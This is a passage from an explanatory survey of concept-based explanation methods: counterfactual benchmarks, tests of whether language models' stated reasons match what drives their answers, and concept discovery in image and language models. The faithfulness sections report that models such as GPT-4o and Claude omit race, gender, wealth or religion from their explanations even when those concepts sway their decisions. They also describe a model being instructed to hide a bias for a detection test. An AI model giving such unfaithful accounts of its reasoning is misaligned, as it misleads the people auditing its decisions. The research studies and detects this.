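Edits by language models beat lookups on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference counterfactuals, because human edits favour methods that edit as people do. The structural counterfactuals are new texts, so a method can't match them by imitating an editor. An earlier result from Gat and colleagues fits this account. They built a second benchmark, about people's stances on topics such as abortion, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals. Their main conclusions also held there, as one would expect if GPT-4 was asked to change one thing.

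Gemini lacked the equations it needed to work out that the male applicant should have a degree, but this can't be the main reason it lost. In the symptoms dataset, only sensitivity to light and nasal congestion affect anything else (both can cause headaches), so there is very little to work out, yet Gemini's edits did worst there, with an error of 0.67. Approx and ConVecs also ignore knock-on effects, since they search for a man with the *same* education, and they did well.

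The wording seems a more likely cause. In one printed pair, GPT-4o had to remove a patient's slight weakness from a post. Deleting a sentence could have done this, but GPT-4o rewrote most of the post, including the part about birdwatching, and any effect of the rewriting counts towards the effect of weakness. Matching compares texts all written by GPT-4o and averages three of them, which may cancel some of these accidental differences.

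The choice of prompt made little difference. The researchers tried four prompts on the CVs. The one they describe as the best and used for the main comparison had an error of 0.57, although another had 0.54. Fine-tuned matching averaged 0.28 on the same three networks. When GPT-4o judged the CVs, however, Gemini's edits had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching, though their order-faithfulness was slightly lower.

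The better reference depends on the analyst's question. A careful edit suits the question of whether an employer's network would have treated this applicant differently had her CV named another race. A structural counterfactual suits a question about everything that would follow from having been born someone else, provided that its equations describe the right world. Nobody has to guess what the structural counterfactual is, but it includes the text generator's habits. Toker and colleagues point out that language models write a growing share of real documents, including CVs. GPT-4o's habits are less of an artefact for those documents, but most applicants presumably still edit what the model gives them. If a method does well against only one of the two references, that is weak grounds for trusting it on human writing.

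### Race, gender and age

The same pairs show how strongly each network responds to a concept. *Sensitivity* is the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, averaged over texts, and can range from 0 to 2. The "true effect" is the corresponding change in the label according to the equations.

| Concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
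| Race (nurses) | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Gender (nurses) | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Age (nurses) | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Race (CVs) | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender (CVs) | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Age (CVs) | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. This is more striking for GPT-4o because the researchers told it to take demographic information into account.

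GPT-4o's sensitivity to race in the nurse interviews contradicts the general claim. It was 0.724, the highest of the five networks and well above the true effect of 0.484. Changing the race in the equations also changes the nurse's licence, department and seniority, so this doesn't establish that GPT-4o judged nurses by race. GPT-4o responded most strongly to department (1.203), and a change of race can move a nurse between departments further than a change of gender can. Much of the 0.724 may therefore be a response to the nurse's department, such as a psychiatric ward or emergency room.

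It is also doubtful that training explains the low numbers. Llama-3.1 was about equally sensitive to every concept in the interviews, including department (0.208 to 0.227). GPT-4o responded about as little to a nurse's years of service (0.256) as to age, and about as little to an applicant's certificates (0.227) as to gender. Neither model had seen the invented worlds during training, and there is no reason for their judgements to follow those worlds' equations.

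Both models date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones, so the table is little evidence of how a language model would screen CVs in late 2026.

### Letting another model list the concepts

The equations in *LIBERTy* also fix the list of concepts. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to identify the concepts in each question, so it needs no prepared list. It compares the concepts that influence a model's answer with the ones the model cites as its reasons.

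In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70. Its explanations mentioned skills and often age, but never gender.

For each question, GPT-4o lists the concepts, sorts them into broad categories and edits the question to remove or replace one concept at a time. Each edit is meant to leave all other concepts unchanged. This measures the *direct effect* of a concept, whereas *LIBERTy* measures the *total effect*, which also includes the effects of any changes the concept causes in other concepts. Matton and colleagues chose direct effects because they expect an explanation to include what directly influenced the answer.

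They then put the original question and every edited version to the model 50 times each. They measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *p* is the probability of an answer to the original question and *q* its probability after the edit, then

*effect = sum over all answers of q × ln(q / p)*

The result is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. For the nursing applicants, the first candidate's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.70 and the second's falls from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect of this edit is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. A concept's effect is the average effect of its edits.

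With only fifty answers, if a language model gives an answer three times before an edit and six times after it, the edit may have done nothing. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate all the effects together in a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. For each edit, the Bayesian model estimates a shift β in the log odds of each answer relative to a baseline answer. It assumes that the shifts for a category of concepts, such as social identity, follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it learns the width of the curve from all the questions. If edits to identity often change the answers, the curve is wide and the estimated shift stays close to the observed one, whereas if edits to the time or place rarely matter, the curve is narrow and a small shift is pulled towards zero. Because the curve is centred on zero, gender can favour one answer in one question and the opposite answer in the next.

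GPT-4o also identifies which concepts the explanations present as reasons, excluding facts merely repeated from the question. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between the size of a concept's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it. The score is near 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with little effect. Because a question may have only three concepts, a second hierarchical model is used to make the estimates of these correlations more stable.

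### What the reasons left out

The first test used 30 questions adapted from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Each describes two people and asks a question that the description usually doesn't contain enough information to answer. Faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Surprisingly, the oldest model scored highest, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order could easily differ on other questions.

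The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o | Share of GPT-4o's explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
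| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", citing the situation's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no clearer. Mentioning wealth had made it less likely to choose one of them. Matton and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the questions. They attribute it to safety training, which is plausible, though they didn't test a model without such training.

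The explanations also left out social bias. One question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time. When an edit swapped their identities, so that a Black man was asking about prices, GPT-4o chose that person more than twice as often, but its explanations never cited race. Claude, by contrast, cited the pair's identities in 54% of its explanations for this question, although they had almost no effect on its answers.

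As a check, Matton and colleagues looked at the five questions with a clear answer, such as who stayed in the car when one person had "stayed in the driver's seat". All three models scored 0.95.

A high score can still be misleading, because a correlation ignores the size of the effects. In a question about a wheelchair user and a jogger, no concept had an effect of more than 0.03 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o still scored 0.80 because it cited the people's activities every time, even though they had hardly any measurable influence.

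### Exam questions about patients

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, faithfulness was lower: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question concerns a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses fluids and food. Claude usually recommended cognitive-behavioural therapy. When the researchers deleted the statement that she was "alert and oriented", its most frequent answer became in-patient psychiatric care. The change may be medically sound, but Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state and always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect on its answers.

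The method probably causes some of the low scores. Removing the word "anorexic" had little effect on any of the models, although it seems the most important word in the question. The models could presumably still infer the condition, because the patient denies being underweight and refuses meals. A model that cites anorexia then looks unfaithful, even though its explanation may be right. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing related concepts together. Replacing a concept causes less of a problem than removing it, because the new value leaves less to infer. However, they used only removals on the medical questions. They also found mistakes in 10% of a sample of the medical edits and 6% of the BBQ edits.

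### Are the reasons any use?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit a language model's explanations of itself, partly because small changes to a prompt can alter the answers. An edit meant to change a concept might then change the answer through its wording alone. The BBQ results are somewhat reassuring, because most edits to the time or place had very little effect.

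Other researchers test whether the explanations help predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave one model's explanation to a second model, which had to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped people too, but how much depended on how the researchers had constructed the related questions. These results are compatible with Matton and colleagues' findings. An explanation that cites skills and omits gender can help predict the next decision if only the skills change, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what happens when the gender changes.

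Training may reduce the gap. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for explanations that mention an added piece of information if, and only if, it changed the model's decision.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to seven newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model reads 30 of the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, and proposes concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, it writes one version of an application that emphasises the concept and one that removes or weakens it. The researchers count how often the decision changes from rejection to approval and how often the reverse happens, then test whether the difference could be due to chance. They report a concept only if the tested model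 cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. Every unmentioned gender effect in the study favoured women, and every unmentioned race effect favoured the minority group. The hiring effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points.

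The method also found concepts that an earlier, manual study of the same CVs had not covered. One model, QwQ-32B, favored applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description included no language requirement. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favored loan applications written in a formal tone. An auditor with a standard list of protected groups would probably not have tested for Spanish or formal tone.

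To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one of the Gemma models to favour or penalise a concept without saying so. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right each time. When they told the model to state the bias openly, the method correctly left it out of the report in all 40 cases.

Because the test compares changes in the two directions, it misses a concept that helps some applicants and harms an equal number of others. Matton and colleagues' measure would have detected such a concept because it ignores direction. Arcuschin and colleagues also discarded 42% of the proposed concepts because the edits seemed to change something else. The language model that proposes the concepts is given the applications but not the decisions, so it can only suggest what looks relevant in the text, and any concept it doesn't propose goes untested.

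## ImageNet photographs: finding visual concepts without a list

An analyst can look for recurring patterns in the network's own activations instead of asking a language model to guess which concepts matter. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). They tested it on the image classifier Inception V3, using 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

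### Fifty police vans in 7,250 pieces

To explain the class "police van", ACE goes through five steps:

1. Take 50 training photographs of police vans. Cut each one into about 15 large segments, then again into about 50 medium ones and 80 small ones. The three sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each of the roughly 7,250 segments to the size the network expects, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activations in a late layer.
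3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with *k-means*. This algorithm places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats. Then keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Drop the clusters that are rare in the class. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the photographs. It also stays if they come from more than a quarter and number over 50, or if they number over 100 (presumably counted before the trimming to 40).
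5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the examples of the concept.

The fourth step keeps the asphalt cluster because asphalt appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, but it discards grass that appears in only one. The TCAV scores then indicate that the police lettering and the tyres matter to the prediction and the asphalt doesn't. ACE also showed that a carousel's lights matter more than its seats.

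Nobody had to think of lettering or tyres beforehand, but the fourth step can discard concepts that matter in only a few photographs. It would almost certainly discard a watermark that appeared in five of the 50, even if the network relied on it heavily in those five. ACE keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments it cuts out.

### Can people tell what the clusters are?

Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the one that didn't belong. The participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. This was a fairly easy test of ACE, because the method had already discarded every segment far from a cluster's centre.

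In a second test, people saw four segments from one cluster next to four random segments from the same class, and picked the cluster as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They then described the cluster in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They agreed that the segments belong together but not on which concept they show. The distinction between a person and a face matters if an analyst wants to know whether the network needs a face or only a body.

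Some clusters also look like duplicates. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may represent the three differently, or the algorithm may have split one concept into three. A few other clusters made little sense to the researchers, though none was among the five most important for its class.

### Adding and removing the top concepts

To check the importance scores, the researchers took 1,000 new photographs and assigned each segment to its nearest concept. The network reached about 80% of its original accuracy when it saw only the five most important concepts. When the researchers removed those five, it misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right.

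They also made collages by scattering segments of a class's four most important concepts over a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The network could recognize "zebra" from patches of zebra skin alone and "basketball" from jerseys alone.

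This is better evidence of influence than a TCAV score alone, because the researchers changed the input and watched the output. The evidence is still rough. The largest segments can contain much of the object, so some collages nearly show the network the object itself. Blanking out part of a photograph also produces an image unlike anything in the training data, which may cause some of the lost accuracy.

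### From clusters to mixtures

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows lettering on a white door has to count as either lettering or a door. The method also relies on segments with similar activations looking similar to people, and on the analyst picking a suitable layer and number of clusters.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) changed several of these choices. They used rectangular crops instead of segments, because networks are often trained on crops but rarely on shapes surrounded by grey. They selected photographs by the class the network predicted, right or wrong, so that the network's mistakes would be included. They also let each crop contain a mixture of concepts.

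Write *A* for a table of activations with one row per crop. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) approximates *A* by the product of two smaller tables. *W* holds the concept directions, and *U* records how much of each concept each crop contains:

*(U, W) = the tables with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0 that minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²*

The squared expression in double bars is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and their reconstruction. Suppose the direction for lettering is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for white door is (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is then two parts lettering and one part white door. K-means would instead have to replace the crop with a single cluster centre. Because *U* and *W* cannot contain negative numbers, concepts cannot cancel one another, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

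In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) treated both methods as *dictionary learning*, the search for a set of directions that can rebuild the activations. K-means allows one direction per segment, and NMF allows any non-negative mixture of directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative amounts but requires the directions to be at right angles. Sparse autoencoders, which the next section explains, limit how many directions are used at once.

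### Smaller concepts and their importance

Late layers tend to blend several concepts of a class into one. If a concept makes no sense, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which may split the concept into sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, who tried to find the odd one out among five crops of the same class. Experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, while laypeople were right 61% and 67% of the time. Only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. Both groups also saw a crop and chose whether it fit better with the concept's set or the sub-concept's, and about three quarters chose the sub-concept.

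CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of every concept in a crop by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get a class score *Y*. Repeating this many times shows how much of the variation in *Y* depends on each concept. If *M*ᵢ is the random multiplier for concept *i*, its *total Sobol index* is

*Sᵢ = (average variance of Y when only Mᵢ varies) / (variance of Y when all the multipliers vary)*

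If *Y* = 3*M*₁ + *M*₂, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If *Y* = *M*₁ × *M*₂, both have an index of 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each index includes the full effect of the interaction between the two concepts.

Unlike TCAV, the Sobol index depends on how much the score changes. But it is based on variance, which has no sign, so a concept that counts against a class can look as important as one that counts for it. In a test on more than 100,000 images, adding or removing concepts in order of their Sobol index changed the output faster than using their TCAV order. The test somewhat favours the index, which is also computed by turning concepts up and down in the reconstructed activations.

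In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Fel and colleagues then tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output. Participants studied photographs with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for new photographs. *Utility* is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

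| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six kinds of heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky classifier had a bias that participants were meant to find. Those who saw CRAFT's full explanation predicted the classifier's answers correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanation. For leaves, which non-experts find hard to tell apart, CRAFT helped only slightly more than the best heatmap. In the fox task, which involved understanding complicated errors, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw ACE's concepts chose correctly between two answers only 47% of the time. Discovered concepts therefore helped most when the network had one simple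 bias.

### How much of the accuracy comes back?

ACE and CRAFT rank concepts, but a ranking doesn't show whether the concepts together account for what the network does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for this. For each part of an input, they record how closely its activations align with each concept direction, and set weak alignments to zero. They train a small network to turn these numbers back into a full set of activations, and pass the result through the rest of the original network. The *completeness score* is

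*η = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)*

A score of 1 means the concepts recover all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. In one test, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97 for a network that judged film reviews with 90% accuracy. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%.

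The completeness score can fall sharply when one concept is missing. Suppose a network uses ten concepts, each present half the time, independently of the others, and outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of them are present. An analyst who has found only nine can do no better than guess the output, so those nine concepts have a completeness of 0.

Yeh and colleagues also search for complete sets of concepts directly. They train the concept directions to predict the right labels, while favouring directions that lie close to actual image patches and differ from one another. They tested the method on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. People who looked at the patches closest to each discovered direction identified all five shapes on average, compared with 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method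 found 53 concepts after near-duplicates were removed, including a grass texture important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

### Sharing the credit between two concepts

*ConceptSHAP* divides the completeness score among the concepts. It adds them one at a time in every possible order, and credits each with its average increase in completeness. For *m* concepts, the share of concept *i* is

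*sᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]*

where |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*. Suppose that police lettering alone has a completeness of 0.6, tyres alone have 0.4, and the two together have 0.8.

| Order | Credit to lettering | Credit to tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Lettering first | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Tyres first | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
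| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.8. Yeh and colleagues show that this is the only rule that has this property, gives equal shares to interchangeable concepts, gives nothing to useless ones, and produces consistent results when completeness scores are combined.

However, fair division splits credit between duplicates. If a method finds two directions for the same lettering, and completeness is 0.6 with either direction alone and still 0.6 with both, each gets 0.3. The lettering then seems half as important as it is. The three kinds of sea could easily split credit in the same way.

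A more serious limitation is that completeness measures how much information the concepts carry, not whether they influence the network's predictions. A jersey concept would recover most of the accuracy for "basketball" even if the network looked only at the ball, because the small network that Yeh and colleagues train can use the correlation between jerseys and basketball. Their score also counts agreement with the correct labels, so concepts can score well without reproducing the network's mistakes.

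The film reviews show that a concept's influence on predictions can differ from how much information it carries. Adding phrases typical of the first concept, such as "wasting my time", to the test reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10. Phrases typical of the second concept, which covers milder complaints, lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the second concept had the larger share of the completeness score, 0.31 compared with 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps more with mildly negative reviews, which the first misses.

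### Several complete sets

Different sets of concepts can all get a perfect completeness score. For example, if two crops have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), NMF can rebuild them exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which case both crops contain both concepts. It can also rebuild them exactly using (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the directions, in which case each crop contains only one concept. Both factorisations recover everything the network does with these crops. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation in CRAFT is generally not unique.

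A theorem makes the problem more general. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure completeness by how well the concepts recover the network's actual outputs. If the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations by at most a factor *L*, they prove that

*error in recovering the outputs ≤ L × error in rebuilding the activations*

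They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and a non-linear method. The rebuilt network's output errors were about a quarter to a tenth of the limit. According to the theorem, any method that rebuilds the activations well enough gives complete concepts, so completeness can't show which method's concepts are right. For example, treating each individual activation as a concept would give a perfect score. Kůr and colleagues say that their guarantees don't establish what a concept means.

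### When there is only one answer

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked when a method is certain to find the right concepts. They assume that a fixed number of components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generated the images, and that the network's layer stores each component along its own direction. A method *identifies* the components if each direction it returns matches exactly one of them, apart from their order and scale. Leemann and colleagues adapted two classical results and proved two new ones:

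| Method | Conditions that guarantee the right answer |
|---|---|
| PCA | Components are uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie at right angles in the layer |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Components are statistically independent, and at most one follows a bell curve |
| Disjoint mechanisms | In any one image, each component changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | The components' patterns of change in the pixels are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary between images |

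The last two also require the network to ignore every change in an image that the components don't cause, but they allow components to occur together, as concepts in photographs usually do. In an example from Leemann and colleagues, a classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training photographs had dark backgrounds. An explanation that merged darkness with the lantern would have hidden this error.

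Without these conditions, other answers would fit just as well. For example, if two independent components follow bell curves of equal width, their values form a round cloud, which any pair of perpendicular axes describes equally well. Leemann and colleagues also imagine a method that splits the sky into "left sky" and "right sky". If the two always affect the pixels with the same strength, the method could just as well have returned "upper sky" and "lower sky".

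The researchers tested the methods on a classifier of simple coloured shapes, where a score of 1 would mean a perfect match. ICA scored 0.65 when the components were unrelated, but only 0.31 to 0.41 when the colours of the floor and background were correlated. The disjoint method did better in the correlated case, scoring 0.39 to 0.44, but was still far from recovering the components. The researchers acknowledge that most real images don't strictly meet its conditions. An analyst working with ImageNet photographs doesn't know the true components or how many there are, so she can't confirm that any of these guarantees applies.

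### Running the search twice

A researcher can at least check whether the same method gives the same answer twice. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this in *Archetypal SAE* with DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled photographs. They ran each method several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Then they found the best pairing of directions between runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

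| Method | Variation in activations explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues take 0.54 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. It could also mean that every direction turned by about 57 degrees. Either way, two analysts with the same network and photographs could give different explanations. The archetypal version avoids most of this instability by keeping each direction close to a weighted average of real activations.

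Agreement between runs doesn't make the concepts correct. *DUNE* (2026) points out that PCA should give the same directions every time because nothing in it is random. To check correctness, Fel and colleagues added a test with known answers, using collages of four objects drawn from a set of nine to 20. They measured how often the concept that best matched an object correctly showed whether that object was present. On DINOv2, k-means was right 77% of the time, standard sparse autoencoders about 81%, and a strict archetypal sparse autoencoder 95%. The lower figures are poor, since a detector that always answered "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with 20. The methods were also given the number of objects to look for, which no one knows for ordinary photographs.

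### Everywhere except on the rabbit

*Archetypal SAE* found concepts that few people would have listed: the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and one that was active for barbers but not for their customers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of autoencoder to extract 32,000 concepts from DINOv2 and examined which ones mattered for different tasks.

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important concepts was active all over the picture except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the concept disappeared from the surroundings too, so its meaning is closer to "there is a rabbit here, but not in this spot" than to "background". This is strong evidence for searching without a list, but someone who looked only at a heatmap could easily mistake the concept for a background detector and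 conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

Other tasks used different concepts. The 50 concepts most important for outlining objects all followed edges and boundaries. Those for judging distance responded to converging lines, shadows, or sudden changes in texture. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found some concepts for perspective and depth that were active in DINOv2 but not in SigLIP, another vision model, so a list of concepts that suits one network may not suit another.

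Hundreds of DINOv2's concepts are active only in the model's registers, extra slots that don't correspond to any patch of the image. These concepts respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. ACE could not have isolated them because it considers only groups of neighbouring pixels. Each method fixes in advance what form a concept can take, which is a segment for ACE and a direction for CRAFT and the autoencoders. Fel and colleagues suspect that even directions may be the wrong form. They hypothesise that DINOv2 places each patch by its closeness to typical cases, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours, so that a concept would be a bounded region of the activations. Some signs in the geometry support this.

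### Putting names to directions

These algorithms return a set of crops or a direction, without a name such as "lettering", so somebody has to decide what the examples have in common. In ACE and CRAFT, the researchers did this themselves. Naming 32,000 concepts by hand is hardly practical, so others have automated it.

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) extracted directions from the image activations of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which represents words and pictures in the same space. It then named each direction with the closest of the 20,000 most frequent English words. This worked well for concepts such as "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep". Users found the concepts less coherent when the word was a poorer match for the direction. The method still uses a fixed list, but only for naming, and each direction gets the nearest word even if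 no single word fits, as with "everywhere except on the rabbit".

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) has a vision-language model write the concepts instead of choosing them from a fixed vocabulary. The model describes an unlabelled photograph several times, and CLIP scores how well each description fits that photograph and not others. Training then favours the higher-scoring descriptions. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's concepts to the untrained model's for 96% of the images.

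On photographs of skin lesions, the concepts revealed coloured calibration patches that appeared mainly beside benign lesions. Xiang and colleagues removed the training images that these concepts flagged and retrained their classifier. The rate at which a patch caused errors on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, which is an improvement but still dangerously high. Because the concepts describe the photographs rather than the inside of a classifier, they show which shortcuts are available in the data, but an analyst would still have to test whether a particular network uses them.

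## Language models and news headlines: discovering concepts with sparse autoencoders

An analyst who wants to list the concepts inside a language model might start with its neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activations. She could collect the texts that activate each neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. This rarely works, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give this as the main reason for the recent interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

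The usual explanation for mixed neurons is the *superposition hypothesis*. A language model has to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap. For example, a layer might have only two neurons for three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for protests and (0.6, 0.8) for climate change. The first neuron responds to cats and climate change, and the second to protests and climate change, so neither has a single meaning. But most headlines are about only one of the three, so someone who knew the directions could usually tell which. An SAE searches for such directions without anyone naming the concepts first.

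### Rebuilding activations from a few entries

An SAE is a small second network that learns to copy the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. Its *encoder* turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers, the code *z*, in which nearly all the numbers are zero. Its *decoder* turns the code back into an approximation of the activations, *x̂*. Each position in the code is an entry in the dictionary (researchers also say "feature" or "latent") and has its own direction. In one common version,

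*z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂))*

*x̂ = W₂z + b₃*

*W₁* holds the encoder's weights, the columns of *W₂* are the directions, and *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃* are learned offsets. TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any remaining negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² as small as possible. An older version has no TopK step. It keeps the code sparse by adding a penalty to the error:

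*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)*

Suppose a headline about climate change produces the activations (1.28, 1.54) in the two-neuron layer. Assume also that the SAE has found the three directions, that its encoder uses the same directions as weights, and that the offsets are zero. The encoder computes 1.28 for cats, 1.54 for protests and 0.6 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 1.54 = 2.00 for climate change. With *K* = 1, the SAE keeps only the largest value, so the code is (0, 0, 2). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The errors are 0.08 and −0.06, and their squares add up to 0.01.

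The code (1.28, 1.54, 0) would rebuild the activations perfectly, but it describes the headline as partly about cats and partly about protests. TopK rules it out because it uses two entries. In the older version, λ determines which code training favours. At λ = 0.1, the misleading code has a loss of 0.282 and the correct one has a loss of 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, so training favours the correct one. At λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.0282 and 0.03, so training favours the misleading one.

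Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on a layer of 2,304 neurons in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Between 80 and 320 of those entries were active for each word or piece of a word. Like the clustering and factorisation methods for images, an SAE returns directions without names.

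### Naming an entry and scoring the name

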